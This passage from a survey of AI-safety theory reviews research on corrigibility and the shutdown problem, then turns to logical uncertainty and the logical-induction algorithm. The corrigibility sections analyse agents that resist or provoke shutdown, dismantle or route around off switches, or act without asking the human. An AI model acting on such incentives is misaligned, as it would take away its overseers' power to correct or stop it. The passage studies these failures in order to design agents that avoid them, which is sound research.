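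This works only if the robot can't avoid the button. Otherwise, the faulty robot goes around it, and the average is negative again. A large reward for shutting down would stop the faulty robot, but a sound robot would also seek shutdown and do nothing useful. Carey also tried a simple form of utility indifference, with the payoff for shutting down set once the robot reaches the button. This works if going around the button leaves the robot slightly worse off, but fails if it brings even a small benefit, such as letting the robot use the button's parts for something else.

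The theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues still holds, because it assumes that the robot's beliefs about the human's utility are correct given the evidence, and a robot with the wrong model of human rewards doesn't meet that condition. One could write the condition into the theorem, as Lakatos's teacher would, and restrict it to robots with a correct model. But people want a shutdown button mainly for cases in which the model is wrong. Carey instead proposed aiming for a small override module that is simple enough to verify. The robot should have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it, even if the programmers have made large errors elsewhere.

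### When the assistant knows something the human does not

The off-switch game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its main example, an assistant has code for deleting some files, and the human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system. Only the human knows the version, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy code, which suits version 1.0, or modern code, which suits version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

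| Human's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the human has to decide without knowing whether the code is legacy or modern. Running it is worth −1 on average on version 1.0 and 2 on version 2.0, so the human refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. When asked, the human makes the same choices as before, and the average payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Garber and colleagues found that this is the only optimal plan, even though the human is perfectly rational and both players want the same thing.

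Garber and colleagues proved that the assistant can always defer if the human's information includes everything relevant in the assistant's, and that it never needs to defer if its information includes everything relevant in the human's. They also constructed cases in which the assistant defers less when the human learns more or when the assistant learns less, although one might expect either change to increase deference. In other cases, letting the two exchange a limited number of messages also makes the assistant defer less.

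The file-deletion game is a counterexample if corrigibility is meant to provide a switch that works when the assistant's judgement has failed, because the assistant uses that same judgement to decide when to ask the human. If corrigibility is meant to make the assistant helpful, the result is acceptable, because the human is better off with an assistant that sometimes bypasses the switch.

### Thornley's three theorems

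In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) returned to agents with goals of their own but did not assume that they maximize expected utility. Thornley's desiderata are that the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The last is looser than the earlier requirement that the agent act exactly as a maximizer of the original utility function would. Thornley notes that these desiderata are narrower than corrigibility, which also covers repairing the button and building obedient successors.

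The theorems concern preferences between lotteries, which are sets of possible futures, each with a probability. An agent with no preference between two lotteries may be indifferent between them, or it may have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Any small improvement to one option makes an indifferent agent prefer it, but an agent with a preferential gap can still have no preference. For example, someone torn between careers in law and music will probably still be torn if the law firm adds $100 to the salary.

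In the First Theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, and its choice affects only the probability of a press. The theorem has six premises:

1. The agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on which other lotteries are available (Option Set Independence).
2. It predicts what it would do at the next step and uses the prediction to judge its present actions (Backward Induction).
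3. It doesn't care in itself whether it has tried to manipulate the button (Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation).
4. Shifting probability between things it is indifferent between makes no difference to it (Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries).
5. If it weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z (Transitivity).
6. It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower one (Better Chances).

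Such an agent will reliably try to keep the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers the future in which the button stays unpressed, and to get it pressed if it prefers the future in which it shuts down. It is safe only if it has no preference between the two futures.

The Second Theorem shows how rarely an agent can lack a preference between a short run and a long one. It keeps Option Set Independence and Transitivity and adds Completeness, which rules out preferential gaps. Under these conditions, an agent that lacks a preference between X and Y must prefer anything better than X to Y. In Thornley's example, an agent discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. Of the 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, the agent can lack a preference in at most 6, so in at least 30 it has a reason to want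 the button pressed or unpressed.

The Third Theorem concerns an agent that must give something up to manipulate the button. An agent is patient if it will accept less now for more later. For example, a patient agent might prefer discovering 101 facts at the second step to discovering 50 at the first, and be indifferent between shutting down at once and shutting down after a step in which it discovers nothing. If its preferences satisfy Completeness and Transitivity, it will give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown at the second step and discover 101 instead. More patient agents will give up more to prevent shutdown, and an agent with no patience would be of little use.

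Thornley looked for a premise that a useful agent could violate. An agent that didn't think one step ahead would be useless, and an agent that violated Better Chances would not act sensibly under uncertainty. Armstrong's indifferent agents violate Option Set Independence, but they have the failures that Soares and colleagues found. Developers could also train an agent to dislike manipulating the button, but Thornley doubted that anyone could be confident in the result. The agent might learn to avoid only the methods of blocking the button that it met in training, or a large enough prize might outweigh its dislike. Thornley found no premise that was clearly both possible and helpful to give up, but mentioned Completeness as one he was exploring.

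### Preferences only between runs of the same length

The "POST" in the title of Thornley's 2025 paper stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is the whole course of events up to shutdown. The fact-finding agent would still prefer 5 facts to 4 between two runs of the same length, but it would have a preferential gap between every long run and every short one. It would then have no preference in any of the 36 pairs, and the Second Theorem doesn't apply because the agent's preferences are incomplete.

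A gap in the agent's preferences doesn't by itself determine what the agent will do, because the First Theorem doesn't cover agents without a preference. Thornley therefore added conditions and derived a rule for choice under uncertainty: the agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely runs of different lengths are. Under this rule, it won't give anything up to change the chance of an early shutdown.

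Hudson (2025) objects in *Corrigibility Transformation* that very unlikely events can then dominate the agent's choices, making it much less useful or even incorrigible. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to short and long runs. Plan A yields 10 facts in a long run and none in a short one, while plan B yields 8 and 6. The agent scores A at 5 and B at 7, so it chooses B. If the chance of a short run is only one in a million, that choice loses almost 2 facts on average.

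An older objection applies to incomplete preferences in general. Suppose an agent's preferences don't rank a long run with 4 facts against a short run with 3. The agent might swap the long run for the short one. It could then swap the short run for a long run with 3 facts, which is worse than the long run it started with. A defender can reply that the agent need only refuse any option worse than one it has already given up. This answers the older objection but not Hudson's, which arises in a single choice.

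### Human control as the only goal

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes making corrigibility the agent's whole purpose. The agent's overriding goal would be to empower designated people, its principals, to guide, correct and control it. The fifth desideratum no longer applies, because the agent has no other goal to pursue. It would make paperclips only if its principals asked for them. The other four desiderata, and the repair of broken safety measures, are supposed to follow from the single goal. Harms has compared solving the shutdown problem on its own to building an animal by growing each organ separately and then stitching them together.

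In 2024 Harms also tried to write the aim as a formula. A person has power, on this account, if what happens depends on what they do and what they do depends on their values. A queen whose servants read her face and bring her favourite dish, whatever she orders, has no power over dinner even though she always likes it. The measure draws two sets of values, v and v′, at random and takes the difference between two averages:

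power = E[v(outcome when the person acts on v but holds v′)] − E[v(outcome when the person acts on v′ and holds v′)].

The first term rewards the AI for doing what the person's actions call for, even if it can tell that the person's values are different. The second term was meant as a baseline, so that a person whose actions made no difference would have a power of zero.

About a year later, while working through a toy problem, Harms found that the minus sign breaks the formula. An AI can score highly by obeying when the person's actions don't match the person's values and, when they do match, making the world as bad as possible by the standards of most possible values. The mismatched cases make the first term large, and the matched cases make the second term, which the formula subtracts, as low as possible. In real life people's actions mostly do match their values, so an AI that maximized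 this measure would set out to ruin the world.

Dropping the second term removes this incentive but creates another: an AI with ambiguous instructions could gather resources that would be useful under most possible values. Harms abandoned the formula and kept it only as a warning. The counterexample refutes only one attempt to formalize the verbal definition, not the definition itself. But Harms also withdrew some of the support for the verbal definition, which had rested partly on the hope that an almost corrigible AI would help people find and fix its remaining flaws. A small change to an AI system may greatly change its corrigibility, and correcting the last flaws might require a very different system.

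### Free permission to refuse

Hudson started with an agent's original goal and asked how to change it so that the agent would accept updates to it, including shutdown as a special case. Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would be the same even if legitimate signals could never change that goal. An agent with such a goal has no reason to avoid the signals or to provoke them.

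The designers first let the agent reject updates without losing any value, so it has no reason to give up value to sabotage them. They then score each action by the long-run value the agent would expect under its original goal if it rejected updates, whether or not it actually does, and add a small bonus for accepting them. Suppose a task is worth 10, unplugging the off switch reduces that value by 1, and there is a 0.5 chance of a stop request. With a bonus of 0.1, the scores are as follows:

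| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task, reject updates | 10 | 10 |
| Do the task, accept updates | 5 | 10.1 |
| Unplug the switch, reject updates | 9 | 9 |
| Unplug the switch, accept updates | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent does the task, leaves the switch alone and accepts any request to stop. It maximizes only the score for its present action, but that score includes the long-term consequences, so it can still plan ahead.

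This resembles utility indifference but avoids the failure with the coin and the mechanical arm. Hudson's formula takes the expectation supposing that the agent rejects a press, rather than conditioning on there being no press, and rejecting a press doesn't affect the coin. Building the arm is therefore worth 5, the same as watching. The designers can also give the agent its score after it chooses an action but before it acts, so it gains nothing by changing its own beliefs or goal.

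Carey's example of a robot that has a use for the button's parts is still a problem. If dismantling the button helps with the task, doing so scores higher, so the agent does it. Hudson's definition even counts this as corrigible, because the agent would do the same if its goal could never change. The paper concedes part of this in a footnote: sabotage that doesn't lower the agent's score is not strictly discouraged, so designers have to make sure that sabotage lowers it.

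To handle successors, Hudson lets an agent reject updates to everything it builds and adds a penalty for building anything incorrigible. This assumes the designers can tell which actions create such agents, and Hudson says defining them needs more research. The penalty also changes the goal on which the method preserves performance.

Hudson trained agents in two small grid worlds. In the first, an agent on its way to a target could disable tiles that sent legitimate or illegitimate shutdown signals, and was supposed to disable only the illegitimate ones. Agents with the transformed goal usually did so. Ordinary agents, agents rewarded for being updated, and agents hard-coded to accept updates almost never did. In the second world, agents picked ripe and unripe fruit, and picking supervised unripe fruit triggered a change of goal. The transformed agents again came closest to the intended behaviour.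 A large reward for updates also worked fairly well, but its main fault was that agents often passed over ripe fruit beside them to get updated. These tests show that simple agents can learn the transformed goal, but Hudson had not yet tried it on language models.

### Five goals in order of priority

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, a paper for a 2026 workshop on machine ethics, Nayebi keeps the 2015 list but gives up the single utility function. Nayebi first proves that no single reward, added up over time with a discount factor between 0 and 1, can satisfy all five desiderata in every environment where shutting down earns 0 forever and tampering with the reward earns more than twice the highest normal reward at every later step. Hudson's result doesn't contradict this, because the transformed goal has a discount factor of exactly 0.

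Nayebi's agent has five goals: waiting for approval, preserving access to the off switch, telling the truth, avoiding large or irreversible effects, and doing its task. It adds them up with weights that make the safety goals dominate. For example, waiting scores +1 and acting without approval scores −1, and this difference is weighted heavily enough to exceed anything the agent could gain by not waiting. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), which treats the shutdown problem as related to the off-switch game, names a similar idea in its title. With non-Archimedean utilities, no amount of a lesser good makes up for the loss of a greater one.

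Nayebi proves that in a single round, the best policy always waits, tells the truth and leaves the switch working. The drawback is that the agent does nothing without permission. Carey had considered a similar agent, which is indifferent and lets the human break ties, and thought it undermined the reason for giving the machine any autonomy. In the file-deletion game, always waiting earns an average of 1 instead of 1.75. But Nayebi's agent can also send messages. If it tells the human which kind of code it has, the human runs only code that works and the average rises to 2, so the loss from waiting depends on how much the agent can explain.

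The guarantee for many rounds is much weaker. It bounds the probability of a safety failure when the agent has learned its goals imperfectly, but only if each safety margin exceeds 2Bγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and B is the largest total reward in a round. The smallest margin is no larger than the fourth weight, and B is more than four times that weight, so γ must be below 1/9, which means the agent values a reward in the next round at less than a ninth of the same reward now. The bound also grows exponentially with the number of rounds. For γ = 0.1 and ten rounds, it multiplies the agent's errors by more than a billion.

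Successors are safe in this model because the action that creates them copies the agent's values into them. Nayebi also proves that without such a restriction, no program can decide for every possible agent whether that agent will ever violate corrigibility. Checks over a limited number of steps are still feasible.

### What became of the five desiderata

The later definitions avoid the conflict between the fourth and fifth desiderata by leaving out successors or loosening the requirement to pursue the normal goal.

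| Definition | Shuts down when told | Doesn't prevent or cause a press | Successors obey too | Otherwise pursues its normal goal | Known counterexample or gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | Only while the press is informative | Kept if the human is rational and well informed | Not covered | Replaced by the human's utility | Sign error; file deletion |
| Thornley, with incomplete preferences | Kept | Kept | Left out | Weakened to "competently" | Unlikely run lengths can dominate choices |
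| Potham and Harms | Meant to follow from human control | Meant to follow from human control | Meant to follow from human control | Dropped | Harms's formula rewards ruining the world |
| Hudson | Kept | Kept, unless disabling the switch is free or useful | Added by a penalty | Kept, apart from that penalty | Dismantling a switch for its parts |
| Nayebi | Strengthened to asking before every action | Kept | Built into the model | Comes last | Weak guarantee over many rounds |

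The later definitions differ most on whether an agent would repair a broken safety measure, which the five desiderata don't require. In the first example above, a robot whose switch had broken would give up to 4 units of utility to mend it, because asking the human raises its expected utility from 2 to 6. Harms's agent should mend the switch because its principals need it. Nayebi's agent has a reason not to, because its second goal penalizes any change in the switch's expected condition relative to doing nothing, even an improvement.

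## Probabilities for unproved mathematical sentences

The robot in the off-switch game is uncertain about what a human wants, but it knows everything that follows from its own beliefs. Probability theory assumes the same of every agent. One of its rules is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let φ be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". If φ is true, arithmetic proves it, and so also proves that 1 + 1 = 2 implies φ. An agent that obeys the rule must then be at least as sure of φ as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has never calculated a digit of π. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) traces recognition of this problem back at least to I. J. Good in 1950.

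Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about something that calculation alone could settle, such as a digit of π, whereas finding out how a coin landed requires looking at it. People handle logical uncertainty fairly well, but it is difficult to say what makes their guesses reasonable. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, notes that most of us would give a probability of 1/10 to any particular value for the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π, although the digit isn't random. Similarly, a reasonable first guess at the probability that a huge number N is prime is 1/ln N, or about 1 in 230 for a number near 10¹⁰⁰.

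### Coherence

The logician Haim Gaifman gave the standard account of probabilities for sentences in 1964. Take a theory such as Peano arithmetic, and let P assign a number from 0 to 1 to every sentence in its language. P is coherent if

1. P(φ) = 1 whenever the theory proves φ, and
2. P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ) whenever the theory proves that φ and ψ are not both true.

It follows that a sentence and its negation have probabilities that sum to 1. Gaifman showed that every coherent P is a weighted mixture of the complete and consistent ways to extend the theory, each of which makes every sentence true or false. A coherent agent can therefore be uncertain about sentences that the theory neither proves nor refutes. But it can't be uncertain about the digits of π, because the theory proves the output of every computation that halts. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues,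 2016) describes coherence as the state of knowledge a reasoner could reach by thinking forever.

No program can calculate a coherent P. If one could, it could go through all the sentences in order and add each sentence or its negation to a list, always choosing one that kept the probability of the whole list above zero. The program would then produce a complete and consistent extension of arithmetic, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, use an argument of this kind to show that a program can at best produce estimates that approach the right value in the limit. No one knows at any finite step how close the current estimate is, or even whether it is too high or too low.

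Abram Demski had described such a process in 2012. The Demski prior picks sentences at random and keeps each one that is consistent with the theory and the sentences already kept. The probability of a sentence is its chance of ending up in the collection. Checking for consistency could take forever, so a program can only look for contradictions with short proofs, allowing longer proofs as time goes on. The estimates approach a coherent P, but this barely constrains the estimates on any particular day. A program that assigns a theorem an arbitrary probability until it finds the proof, then switches to 1, will still be coherent in the limit, but it would be no help in guessing the result of a computation it had no time to run.

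A second natural requirement, also proposed by Gaifman, turned out to be too strong. It says that as an agent checks more cases of a true general sentence, its confidence in that sentence should approach certainty. A Π₁ sentence has the form "every x has this property", where a finite computation can check the property for each x. A Π₂ sentence has the form "for every x there is a y such that…". In July 2013 Will Sawin and Demski proved that a computable process that comes to believe all true Π₁ sentences and meets some plausible coherence conditions must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short true Π₂ sentences. MIRI's *New report* (2014) announced the result.

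The conflict comes from the false Π₂ sentences. If "for every x there is a y" is false, then some x has no such y, and the statement that it has none is a true Π₁ sentence. The agent becomes certain of that statement, so the probability of the false Π₂ sentence goes to 0. If the probabilities of the true ones all stayed above some known positive level, one could sort true Π₂ sentences from false ones by where the estimates settled, which no program can do, even in the limit. The result ruled out a distribution that Marcus Hutter and colleagues had proposed in 2013. Anyone who wanted a computable process that also stayed uncertain about unproved sentences had to give up Gaifman's second requirement.

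### The Benford test

According to *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, Scott Garrabrant began working on the problem in 2013. His first proposal started with arbitrary probabilities. It repeatedly looked for a set of sentences whose probabilities should sum to 1 but didn't, and adjusted them to bring the sum closer to 1. He conjectured that this process would converge. That December he described the idea to Demski, whom he knew only from a local meet-up. Demski thought it was either wrong or equivalent to his own prior.

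They tried to prove the conjecture together, then abandoned the proposal in 2014 because of a counterexample showing that learning that A implies B could sharply lower the probability of B. This can't happen with ordinary conditional probability, because this information rules out only cases in which A is true and B is false. For example, if A and B are independent and each has probability 1/2, learning that A implies B raises the probability of B to 2/3. The counterexample showed that the process would respond to evidence in the wrong direction even if it converged, but it didn't refute the conjecture about convergence.

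In August 2014 the two men visited MIRI, where they discussed the probability that a very late digit of π is 0. Soon afterwards Garrabrant proposed a test case based on Benford's law, which states that in many naturally occurring collections of numbers the first digit is d with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d). For d = 1 this is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.301. The powers of 3 provably follow the law in the long run. Of the first twenty, from 3 to 3,486,784,401, six begin with a 1.

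The Benford test uses powers of 3 far too large to write out. In Donald Knuth's arrow notation, 3↑3 is 3³ = 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, which is 7,625,597,484,987. With three arrows, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents, all 3s, that is 7,625,597,484,987 levels high. Probably nobody will ever know its first digit. For a quick estimate of the probability that the digit is 1, one can hardly do better than to treat the number as a typical power of 3 and answer log₁₀ 2, or about 0.301. A program passes the test if, within a time limit, it assigns probabilities to the sentences claiming that the first digit is 1, and these probabilities approach log₁₀ 2 as the number of arrows grows.

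A programmer could simply write the answer into the program. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, therefore generalized the test to any sequence of sentences that looks random to a fast program. They called a sequence an irreducible pattern with probability p if no fast program can pick out a part of it where the truths are noticeably more or less frequent than p. In the first m sentences that a program W picks out, the frequency of truths must lie within

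c · K(W) · √(log log m) / √m

of p, where K(W) is the length of the program and c is a constant. A sequence of biased coin flips would almost surely stay within this bound. The generalized test requires the right limiting probability on every irreducible pattern.

Garrabrant's blog post *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes an early attempt that failed. The algorithm sampled random programs, kept one that had answered every earlier question correctly, and used it to guess the next answer. This seemed certain to favour programs that gave the Benford sentences their proper probability. The counterexample adds sentences of the form "3↑ⁿ3 begins with a 1 if and only if a certain vastly larger number does". The right probability for such a sentence is 0.301² + 0.699², or about 0.58, because it is true when both numbers begin with a 1 or neither does.

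By the time the algorithm reaches the question about the larger number, it can calculate the first digit of the smaller one. A program that has already guessed at the linking sentence does best to answer consistently with that guess, because a wrong guess will eliminate it anyway. So when asked whether the larger number begins with a 1, the surviving programs answer yes about 58 percent of the time if the smaller one does and about 42 percent of the time if it doesn't, neither of which is close to 30 percent. In the comments, Demski found gaps in the original version of this argument, and Garrabrant repaired it by restricting the questions to the two kinds of sentence involved, though they did not have a full proof.

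In March 2015, Garrabrant found an algorithm that passes the test. To assign a probability to a sentence, it searches for a class that contains the sentence and measures how often members of that class have turned out true. It also searches for subclasses with a different frequency, since one of those would give a better estimate. It then chooses the probability that does best against these checks, favouring classes that a short program can describe.

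This algorithm was progress on guessing, but it lost the Demski prior's coherence in the limit. Garrabrant noticed that the probability it gave a single sentence did not obviously converge as it was given more time. The published paper says that the algorithm is not designed to satisfy the axioms of probability in the limit.

### Inductive coherence

Garrabrant now had one algorithm that guessed well and another that converged, and wanted a single algorithm that did both. In July 2015 he defined an intermediate goal, inductive coherence, without knowing whether anything satisfied it. Call a list of sentences quickly computable if a program can write down the nth sentence in a time bounded by a polynomial in n, and let Mₙ(φ) be the probability of φ on day n. The definition has three conditions:

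1. The probability of a contradiction approaches 0.
2. If each sentence in a quickly computable list provably implies the next, then Mₙ(φₙ) settles on some value.
3. If φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ come from quickly computable lists, and for every n the theory proves that exactly one of them is true, then Mₙ(φₙ) + Mₙ(ψₙ) + Mₙ(χₙ) approaches 1.

Suppose, in the third condition, that every φₙ is a theorem and that ψₙ and χₙ are both the contradiction 0 = 1. Exactly one of the three sentences is true, and the probabilities of the two contradictions go to 0, so Mₙ(φₙ) must approach 1. The agent therefore trusts the nth theorem by about day n, even if the lengths of the shortest proofs grow faster than exponentially. The condition also covers a list that repeats one sentence forever, since such a list is quickly computable, so an inductively coherent process is coherent in the limit.

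Benja Fallenstein showed a couple of months later that a modified Demski prior satisfies the definition. The modified prior samples programs that write lists of sentences, rather than single sentences. After enough draws, it is bound to sample a short program that lists all the theorems in some pattern, which adds them all at once.

However, inductive coherence covers only patterns in what the theory can prove, so satisfying it does not guarantee passing the Benford test. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledged that there is no reason to expect an inductively coherent process to assign a probability of 10 percent to the claim that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is a 7.

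### A market that no trader can beat

In February 2016, while walking to work, Garrabrant saw that the two requirements were cases of a single one, which is that a gambler with limited money must not be able to win an unlimited amount by betting against the program's probabilities. Here the probability of a sentence is the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If a program prices the Benford sentences at 50 cents, a gambler can keep selling shares that pay only 30 cents on average, for an average gain of 20 cents per share. If the price of some sentence swings forever between 40 and 60 cents, a gambler can keep buying at 40 and selling at 60, gaining 20 cents each time.

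Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had defended ordinary probability with a similar argument. An agent whose probabilities are incoherent will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets on which it is certain to lose. But a bookie who knows one theorem that the agent doesn't know can also make a Dutch book against it, so only a logically omniscient agent is safe from every bookie. Ian Hacking in 1967 and Ellery Eells in 1990 had called for a weaker condition. The new idea was to protect the agent only from bookies with limited computing power.

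Garrabrant and colleagues made this precise by defining deductive processes, markets and traders. A deductive process is a program that adds a finite number of theorems to a list each day. A market is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day. A trader places orders each day to buy or sell shares, based on prices up to and including that day's. It is efficient if it can write its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. On a given day, a trader's holdings have a value under each assignment of true or false to sentences that agrees with the theorems listed so far and with the rules for "and", "or" and "not".

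A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and all permitted assignments, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market that no efficient trader exploits satisfies the logical induction criterion and is called a logical inductor.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents and a trader buys one share every day. If the deductive process publishes the sentence on day 10, the trader's holdings are never worth less than −$4.50, their lowest possible value on day 9. From day 10 on, every permitted assignment values each share at $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever. A trader can also profit from unprovable sentences. If neither φ nor ψ is provable but "φ or ψ" is a theorem, ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5 and are together worth at least $10.

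### How the algorithm sets prices

It was not obvious that any program could satisfy the criterion, because prices and trades depend on each other. For example, a sentence can state that its own price today is below 50 cents. If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and traders should buy it; otherwise it is false and they should sell. A trader that switches abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents therefore profits at any price.

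Jessica Taylor, a colleague at MIRI, suggested requiring that a trader's orders vary continuously with prices. A trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must then do neither at some price in between. When a trader can trade on many sentences at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a standard result about continuous functions, guarantees a set of prices at which that trader makes no trades. Garrabrant and Taylor worked out the core of the proof the same day.

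The algorithm lists the efficient traders and gradually combines them into one large trader. Each day it includes more of them, searches for prices at which the combined trader has essentially nothing to buy or sell, and publishes those prices as its probabilities. The combined trader therefore never makes much money. If any of its members could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, so none of them can.

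### Properties that nobody designed in

Researchers had proposed many desiderata for reasoning about unproved sentences, and *Logical Induction* collects seventeen. Its algorithm was built to meet only two, which require that a program can compute the probabilities and that no realistic bettor can exploit them. Ten others follow from these two. According to Garrabrant, the first algorithm his team found that passed the Benford test and had a coherent limit already had nearly all of these properties, and they spent the next six months making the theory clean. The proofs start by assuming that the probabilities, treated as prices, lack a property, and then describe a trader who would get rich as a result.

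| Fault in the prices | What the trader does | Property that follows |
|---|---|---|
| The price of a sentence keeps swinging | Buys low and sells high | Every probability converges |
| A proved sentence stays at 90 cents | Buys a share every day | Theorems approach probability 1 |
| "φ or ψ" costs less than φ and ψ together, though both can't be true | Buys the first and sells the other two | Coherence in the limit |
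| Theorems in a quickly computable list keep starting out cheap | Buys one, waits for its proof, and repeats | Confidence comes before proof |
| Unpredictable digits of π are priced at 20 percent | Sells shares in each of them | Such claims approach 10 percent |

Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no proof covers all inputs at once. Proving this for input n requires running the program, which might take longer than the age of the universe. For large enough n, a logical inductor still gives the claim for input n a probability near 1 by day n. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

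The usual definition of calibration has a counterexample. A reasoner is well calibrated if, for example, half of the statements to which it gives 50 percent turn out to be true. The counterexample uses blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on sentences. Every sentence in a block states that the same extremely distant digit of π is even, and each block uses a different digit. A sensible reasoner gives each sentence 50 percent. But the latest block always contains about nine tenths of the sentences so far, so by the end of each block at least 90 percent or at most 10 percent of them are true. The theorem is therefore weaker: if the frequency of true sentences converges, it converges to the stated probability, and otherwise it keeps returning close to that probability.

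Logical inductors also have accurate beliefs about their own current probabilities and expect their later beliefs to be better than their present ones. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, adds that a logical inductor becomes highly confident that a consistent deductive process will remain consistent for any computable length of time specified in advance. The inductor doesn't prove this, so the result doesn't conflict with Gödel's or Löb's theorem.

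The first twelve desiderata omit Gaifman's property, which is that checking more and more cases of a true general claim should lead to certainty. Sawin and Demski's result implies that the algorithm can't have this property.

### Leading a mathematician back and forth

A logical inductor does not learn a theorem by conditioning its old probabilities on it, the method that probability textbooks recommend. In the blog post *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Demski explained that if a reasoner does learn theorems by conditioning, someone who shows it only correct proofs can push its confidence in an undecided sentence as far up or down as they like, as often as they like.

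The simplest version of the argument is mainly Garrabrant's. It assumes that the reasoner's probabilities are computable, obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and give no theorem a probability of zero. Let x be the undecided sentence. Some theorem y must have P(y | x) of at most 1/2. Otherwise a program could separate all theorems from all refutable sentences by checking whether each sentence's probability given x is above 1/2, and no program can separate them.

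The reasoner now sees a proof of "x implies y", which is a theorem because y is. This rules out the cases in which x is true and y is false, which make up at least half of the probability of x, but none of the cases in which x is false. The odds of x therefore fall by at least half. If x began at 1/2, its probability is now at most 1/3, and after another well-chosen theorem it is at most 1/5. Proofs of the form "not-x implies y" raise it again. Demski compares this to learning of the Banach–Tarski paradox, in which a ball is cut into pieces that can be reassembled into two balls of the original size. The paradox follows from the axiom of choice, and hearing of it may make someone doubt the axiom.

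Demski worried less about malicious teachers than about reasoners who might mislead themselves by their choice of which proofs to look for. Someone at MIRI suggested that the mistake was ignoring how the proofs had been selected. By analogy, a person who sees only red balls from a pit should draw different conclusions depending on whether someone picked them at random.

Sam Eisenstat found a way to account for the source of the proofs, and Demski presented it in *An Untrollable Mathematician* in January 2018. Eisenstat began with a version of the Demski prior that draws sentences one at a time, giving each sentence s a positive chance μ(s), and rejects any that contradict earlier ones by the rules for "and", "or" and "not". He then treated the order of the draws as the order in which the world reveals facts. When someone proves a sentence, the reasoner conditions on that sentence having come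 next, not only on its being true.

While x is undecided, its probability is at least μ(x), the chance that x is the next sentence announced. Likewise, its probability is at most 1 − μ(not-x). If μ(x) and μ(not-x) are both 0.01, no sequence of proofs that leaves x undecided can push its probability below 0.01 or above 0.99. The probabilities also converge to a coherent distribution, which depends on which sentences are eventually announced but not on their order. The impossibility argument does not apply to Eisenstat's prior because it assumes that learning a theorem means conditioning only on its truth, and the prior drops that assumption.

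The protection is weak for most sentences. A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* pointed out that the chances μ must sum to 1, so fewer than a hundred sentences can have a chance above 0.01. For the others, selected proofs might still move the probability across nearly the whole range from 0 to 1.

### What the criterion leaves open

Logical induction guarantees that probabilities will eventually respect any pattern that a fast program can find, but the criterion doesn't limit how long this takes. *Logical Induction* proves that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on any finite number of days, so a market could price 0 = 1 at a dollar for its first million days and still qualify. The known bounds for the paper's algorithm are also poor.

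The algorithm is also far too slow to use. Garrabrant and colleagues note that protecting the market from only a smaller class of traders, such as those that need at most on the order of n² steps, would give a faster logical inductor that detects fewer patterns. The algorithm cannot direct its computation toward a chosen question. Garrabrant and colleagues leave it unclear how well it handles questions about what would follow from a false sentence, which matter for some decision theories.

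Corfield, who had doubted that much of mathematics grows by Lakatos's method, objected in a comment on Yuan's essay that this leaves out what is most interesting about mathematicians' confidence in conjectures, much of which comes from analogies between fields. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who coauthored the paper, replied that a logical inductor will learn any analogy that a fast program can express as two lists of sentences whose truth values usually match. The mathematician Mike Shulman doubted that many useful analogies take that form.

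*Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, presents logical induction as one way to address a limitation of programs that cooperate only after proving that their opponent will cooperate. Such a program either finds the proof in time or doesn't, whereas a logical inductor could assign a probability to the opponent's cooperation while the search continues.

Mercier and colleagues, who come to the subject from the philosophy of science, ask for a computable assignment that "learns *logically*" without knowing every theorem. They suggest requiring only that an agent be certain of B once it has learned both A and that A implies B. They don't cite logical induction, an obvious candidate, but their objection to probabilities that are computable only in the limit also applies to logical inductors. Statisticians also rely on results about infinitely large samples, but they usually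 know how fast the error shrinks as the sample grows.

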